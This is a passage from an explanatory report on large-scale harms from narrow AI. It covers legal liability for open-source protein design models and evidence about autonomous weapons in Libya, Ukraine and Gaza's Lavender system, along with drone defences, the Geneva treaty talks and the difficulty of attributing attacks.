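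The chain of adaptations may also be long. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models were adapted from earlier ones, including 58 built on a single family of protein models. The AI model behind the phage study is also open source, and other researchers have already adapted it for new purposes. Its developers took more care than most, and if someone later removed their precautions, it would be hard to hold the original developers responsible for the result.

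Other developers would have a weaker defence, especially if courts accept Ramakrishnan's argument that misuse of a narrow model is easier to foresee. Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment for only 2.5% of models, and most of those were general-purpose language models, which leaves about a dozen others. Failing to assess a plainly risky tool could count as carelessness, but the lack of an assessment would be much weaker evidence of carelessness if the tool had no obvious dangerous use.

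Such a laboratory currently has few legal duties. Europe's new product liability rules exempt non-commercial open-source software, which would include many university models. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has no single law on biosecurity, and that its July 2026 policy on high-risk research does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a country or other entity of concern. A policy issued in November also requires scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. That policy places duties on the suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the people who develop design tools. If the poisoner had bought DNA from a certified supplier that failed to check his order, the supplier might have broken a rule, but the two laboratories whose model he used might not have.

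## Can autonomous weapons multiply the force of a few people?

A protein model can only propose a design that someone still has to make, whereas the software in an autonomous weapon already controls the explosive. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses "autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention.

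The best-known argument that such weapons could kill on an enormous scale comes from Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures. Most weapons need people to use them, so an army with a million rifles needs a million soldiers. If a weapon finds its own targets, one person can launch as many as he can buy and transport. Russell thought a shipping container could hold a million small ones. He concluded that autonomous weapons would become weapons of mass destruction, cheaper than nuclear bombs and able to kill one group of people in a city while leaving everyone else unharmed.

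Russell's argument is about autonomy that lets one person launch many drones at once, which can multiply force far more than improving accuracy. Suppose 100 pilots fly one drone each and 15% of the drones hit something, for a total of 15 hits. Software that raises the hit rate to 75% would produce 75 hits, and even perfect accuracy would produce only 100. But if each person could launch 100 drones at once, the same 100 people would score 7,500 hits at the 75% rate, and the only limit would be the number of drones.

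### Three abilities and one decision

An autonomous drone needs three narrow abilities. Navigation lets it work out its position, even without a satellite signal. Recognition picks out a vehicle or a person in the camera's picture. Tracking keeps the drone pointed at a moving target. A weapon that combines all three is still a narrow system, because it can only find and hit targets.

None of the three removes the need for a person. A person becomes unnecessary only when software also decides which recognised objects to attack. The table separates weapons whose software makes this decision from other military systems often called autonomous.

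| System | Who or what chooses the target | What carries out the attack | Main limit on the number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | The pilot | The pilot | Pilots |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | Software, for the last stretch | Pilots, though each hits more often |
| System that recommends targets | Software proposes and an officer approves | Ordinary forces | Bombs, aircraft and the time each approval takes |
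| Autonomous weapon | Software | Software | The supply of weapons |

Some weapons have met the Red Cross definition for decades. Guns that defend warships, for example, can fire at incoming missiles automatically. This is one reason experts disagree about whether autonomous weapons already exist. Russell worries about cheap autonomous weapons that hunt people.

### Libya, 2020

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces of the UN-recognised government had pursued retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, had "hunted down" the troops' convoys. It said these weapons could attack without a data connection to their operator.

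The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that one had chosen its own target in any particular attack, although newspapers reported the case as perhaps the first time a machine had killed people autonomously. A drone that can work without a data link can also work with one, and its wreckage looks much the same either way. The manufacturer, STM, said its drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The case is good evidence that an army had bought a weapon with some of these abilities, but it reveals little about what the weapon did.

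### Ukraine, 2024 to 2026

Much more evidence comes from Ukraine, but most of it concerns *terminal guidance*, in which a pilot chooses a target and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, where jamming often cuts the radio link.

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, reports that the Russian and Ukrainian armies had trouble with machine learning in drones in 2024 and early 2025. In one video, a Russian drone locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed.

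*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's study for the Washington think tank CSIS, found that AI was taking over individual functions, but that the systems did not typically find, select and attack targets by themselves. Bondar estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a pilot would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of about seven. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would matter a great deal to an army short of pilots.

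In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, the journalist David Axe (2026) reported in July that Ukraine had begun putting the software on short-range drones on a large scale in 2025, and on drones that reach about 150 miles behind the front in 2026. Ukrainian factories make millions of the short-range drones and tens of thousands of the longer-range ones every year, but Axe does not say how many carry the software.

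A former Ukrainian defence minister said drones carried out 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026), but his figure covers every kind of drone, including those that a person flies all the way to the target. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) described battlefield AI in March as still mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person takes part in each decision. In the New York Times, Varenikova (2026) counted only dozens of AI-assisted strikes by Ukrainian interceptors on Russia's Shahed-type attack drones since the previous November. By comparison, Ukraine says it destroyed 4,859 drones of that type in October 2026 alone (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Neutralizes Nearly 5,000 Russian Shahed Drones in October, General Staff Says*, 2026).

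Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts said nobody had yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack in one dependable weapon. One Ukrainian officer said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. A developer expected that a single operator could eventually direct strikes on several targets at once, a modest version of what Russell predicted.

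That may already be changing. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Like the UN panel's statement about Libya, this describes what a weapon can do, not what one did on a given day. Some evidence about behaviour comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, quoted in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. He says that when jamming disrupts one of these drones, its standard program keeps it looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another program makes it strike wherever it is.

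If he is right, machines are now choosing what to hit in a city of about three million people, although a person chose the city. The harm so far is terrible but far below the threshold. Russian attacks killed 24 people across Ukraine on 2 December, according to *Russia's strikes on Ukraine killed 24 in a single day* (Zoria, 2026). A cruise missile killed six of them at a bus station in Kharkiv, so drones of all kinds killed at most 18.

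### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants but doesn't attack them. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war told him that the software scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 of them.

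The officers said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been mistakes. That figure depends on who counts as a militant, since an "error" means that the system's result differed from an intelligence officer's judgement. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

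The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one, that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. No outside body has inspected the system. The allegations are unusually specific and come from six people with direct experience, but all six were anonymous, and nobody has published the records that could confirm the numbers.

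If the account is accurate, Lavender shows how a few people can do the work of many without an autonomous weapon. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days, while spending half a day on each would take more than 70 years. Proper reviews would have limited the harm because they take so long, much as staff costs once limited harm at Michigan's unemployment agency.

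Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war, but nobody knows how many resulted from a Lavender score. Policy mattered at least as much as software. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks, army officers chose to accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Far fewer people would have died under a stricter limit, even with a list of the same length.

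### What would stop a swarm

Critics of Russell's argument reply that somebody has to build, pay for, move and launch all those weapons. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb is good evidence for this. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers on Russian airfields with 117 drones that it had hidden in trucks and driven deep into the country. President Zelenskyy said that each drone had its own operator and that the operation had taken more than 18 months to prepare. Autonomy could have removed the need for most of the 117 pilots, but it would have done little to shorten the smuggling and planning.

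Defences reduce the number of hits further. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December that his forces were shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If one weapon in five got through and each of those killed one person, it would take five million weapons to kill a million people. A country at war can make that many drones, but a small group almost certainly can't, and it would have trouble hiding the attempt.

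But Ukraine has spent years building those defences, and most cities have none. Jamming, one of the cheaper defences, also works less well against autonomous weapons. Beskrestnov says that electronic warfare cannot bring down or redirect the new Russian drones, and that all the missiles that work against them are imported (Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). Cheaper measures may help for a while. After Spiderweb, Russia painted its aircraft and covered them with tyres, apparently to confuse recognition software.

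The cost of the software is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Developers told Euromaidan Press that a smarter drone needs more computing power, which adds weight and expense to a weapon that is destroyed when it is used. But Kryzhanivska reports that the Russian systems run on cheap, widely available electronics.

So the supply objection is strong against terrorists but weak against states, and it fails completely if the few people are a government. Rulers have always needed soldiers to carry out their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that military machines could remove that check. This has not happened anywhere, and a force able to hold a whole country would probably need much broader AI than a drone does. Turchin and Denkenberger listed such a takeover separately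 from drone swarms. It would damage a society's institutions enough to count as large-scale harm.

### Would better targeting spare civilians?

Some defenders of autonomous weapons think these weapons could make war less cruel. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a machine doesn't panic, take revenge or shoot first to save its own life, so it might follow the laws of war more closely than frightened soldiers do. An accurate weapon can also do the job of several inaccurate ones, with less explosive landing on people who live nearby.

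The hit rates from Ukraine support the second point, at least for vehicles near the front, where few civilians remain. They don't measure whether the software can tell a soldier from a farmer, because the pilot chose the target before the guidance took over. Most of the good evidence is about hitting a chosen target, which is a separate skill from choosing the right one.

The evidence on the second skill is discouraging. According to its users, Lavender was wrong about one person in ten. The drones over Kyiv may attack buildings that no one selected. Armies can also use better accuracy to carry out more attacks instead of to reduce deaths. This doesn't refute Arkin, who was writing about what machines could do if their owners wanted to protect civilians, but it does mean his hope depends on whether the owners want to.

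### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously, and called for negotiations on binding rules (The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). Guterres had wanted those negotiations to begin by the end of the year.

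The treaty's review conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

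On the last night of the conference, states argued largely over wording. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a text from about 2 a.m. would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward".

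Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. They have a point about the worst case, because the law already forbids attacks on civilians. Sending a swarm to kill the people of a city would be a crime whether a person or a machine chose the victims. But that law governs how armies use weapons and does little to stop anyone from making millions of them. If Russell is right that the danger comes from the number of weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention is the more useful model because it also bans production and stockpiles.

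Supporters of a treaty may now negotiate it elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither ban. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the countries most able to build such weapons in large numbers, though it might still make them harder to buy.

### The maker, the commander and the unknown attacker

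The weakest version of the attribution claim is well supported here. STM is publicly known to make the Kargu-2, and the Israeli army has never denied that Lavender is its own. Governments buy weapons from companies they have vetted, and they keep the contracts.

Identifying a weapon's maker does little to establish legal responsibility, because the laws of war place it mainly on the state and the commander. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and commanders can be tried for ordering a crime or for failing to stop one they knew or should have known about. In the United States the maker has extra protection. The Supreme Court held in 1988, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, that a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers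 it knew of. Michigan's software contractors tried a similar defence, which was initially rejected in court.

Somebody always decides to launch an autonomous weapon, so these rules always apply to someone. Defenders of the weapons often say this leaves no responsibility gap, but there may be one after a particular attack, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. A commander who sends out a well-tested weapon that then mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier may have committed no crime, although the state might still owe compensation. There is no known prosecution over an attack by an autonomous weapon, so it is unclear how courts would treat one.

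All of this assumes that investigators know whose weapon it was. In January 2018, thirteen small home-made drones attacked Russian bases in Syria, flying to preprogrammed locations. Russia blamed rebels and hinted at help from a foreign state, but no public evidence establishes who sent them. A drone that steers itself needs no radio signal from a pilot, so investigators have one less way to find whoever launched it.

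The parts may not help investigators much either. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 AI-related components from captured Russian drones and other unmanned systems. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, and most were ordinary commercial electronics. An investigator who traced a chip from an anonymous attack could easily get only as far as an American manufacturer that had sold millions of them and did not know where this one went.
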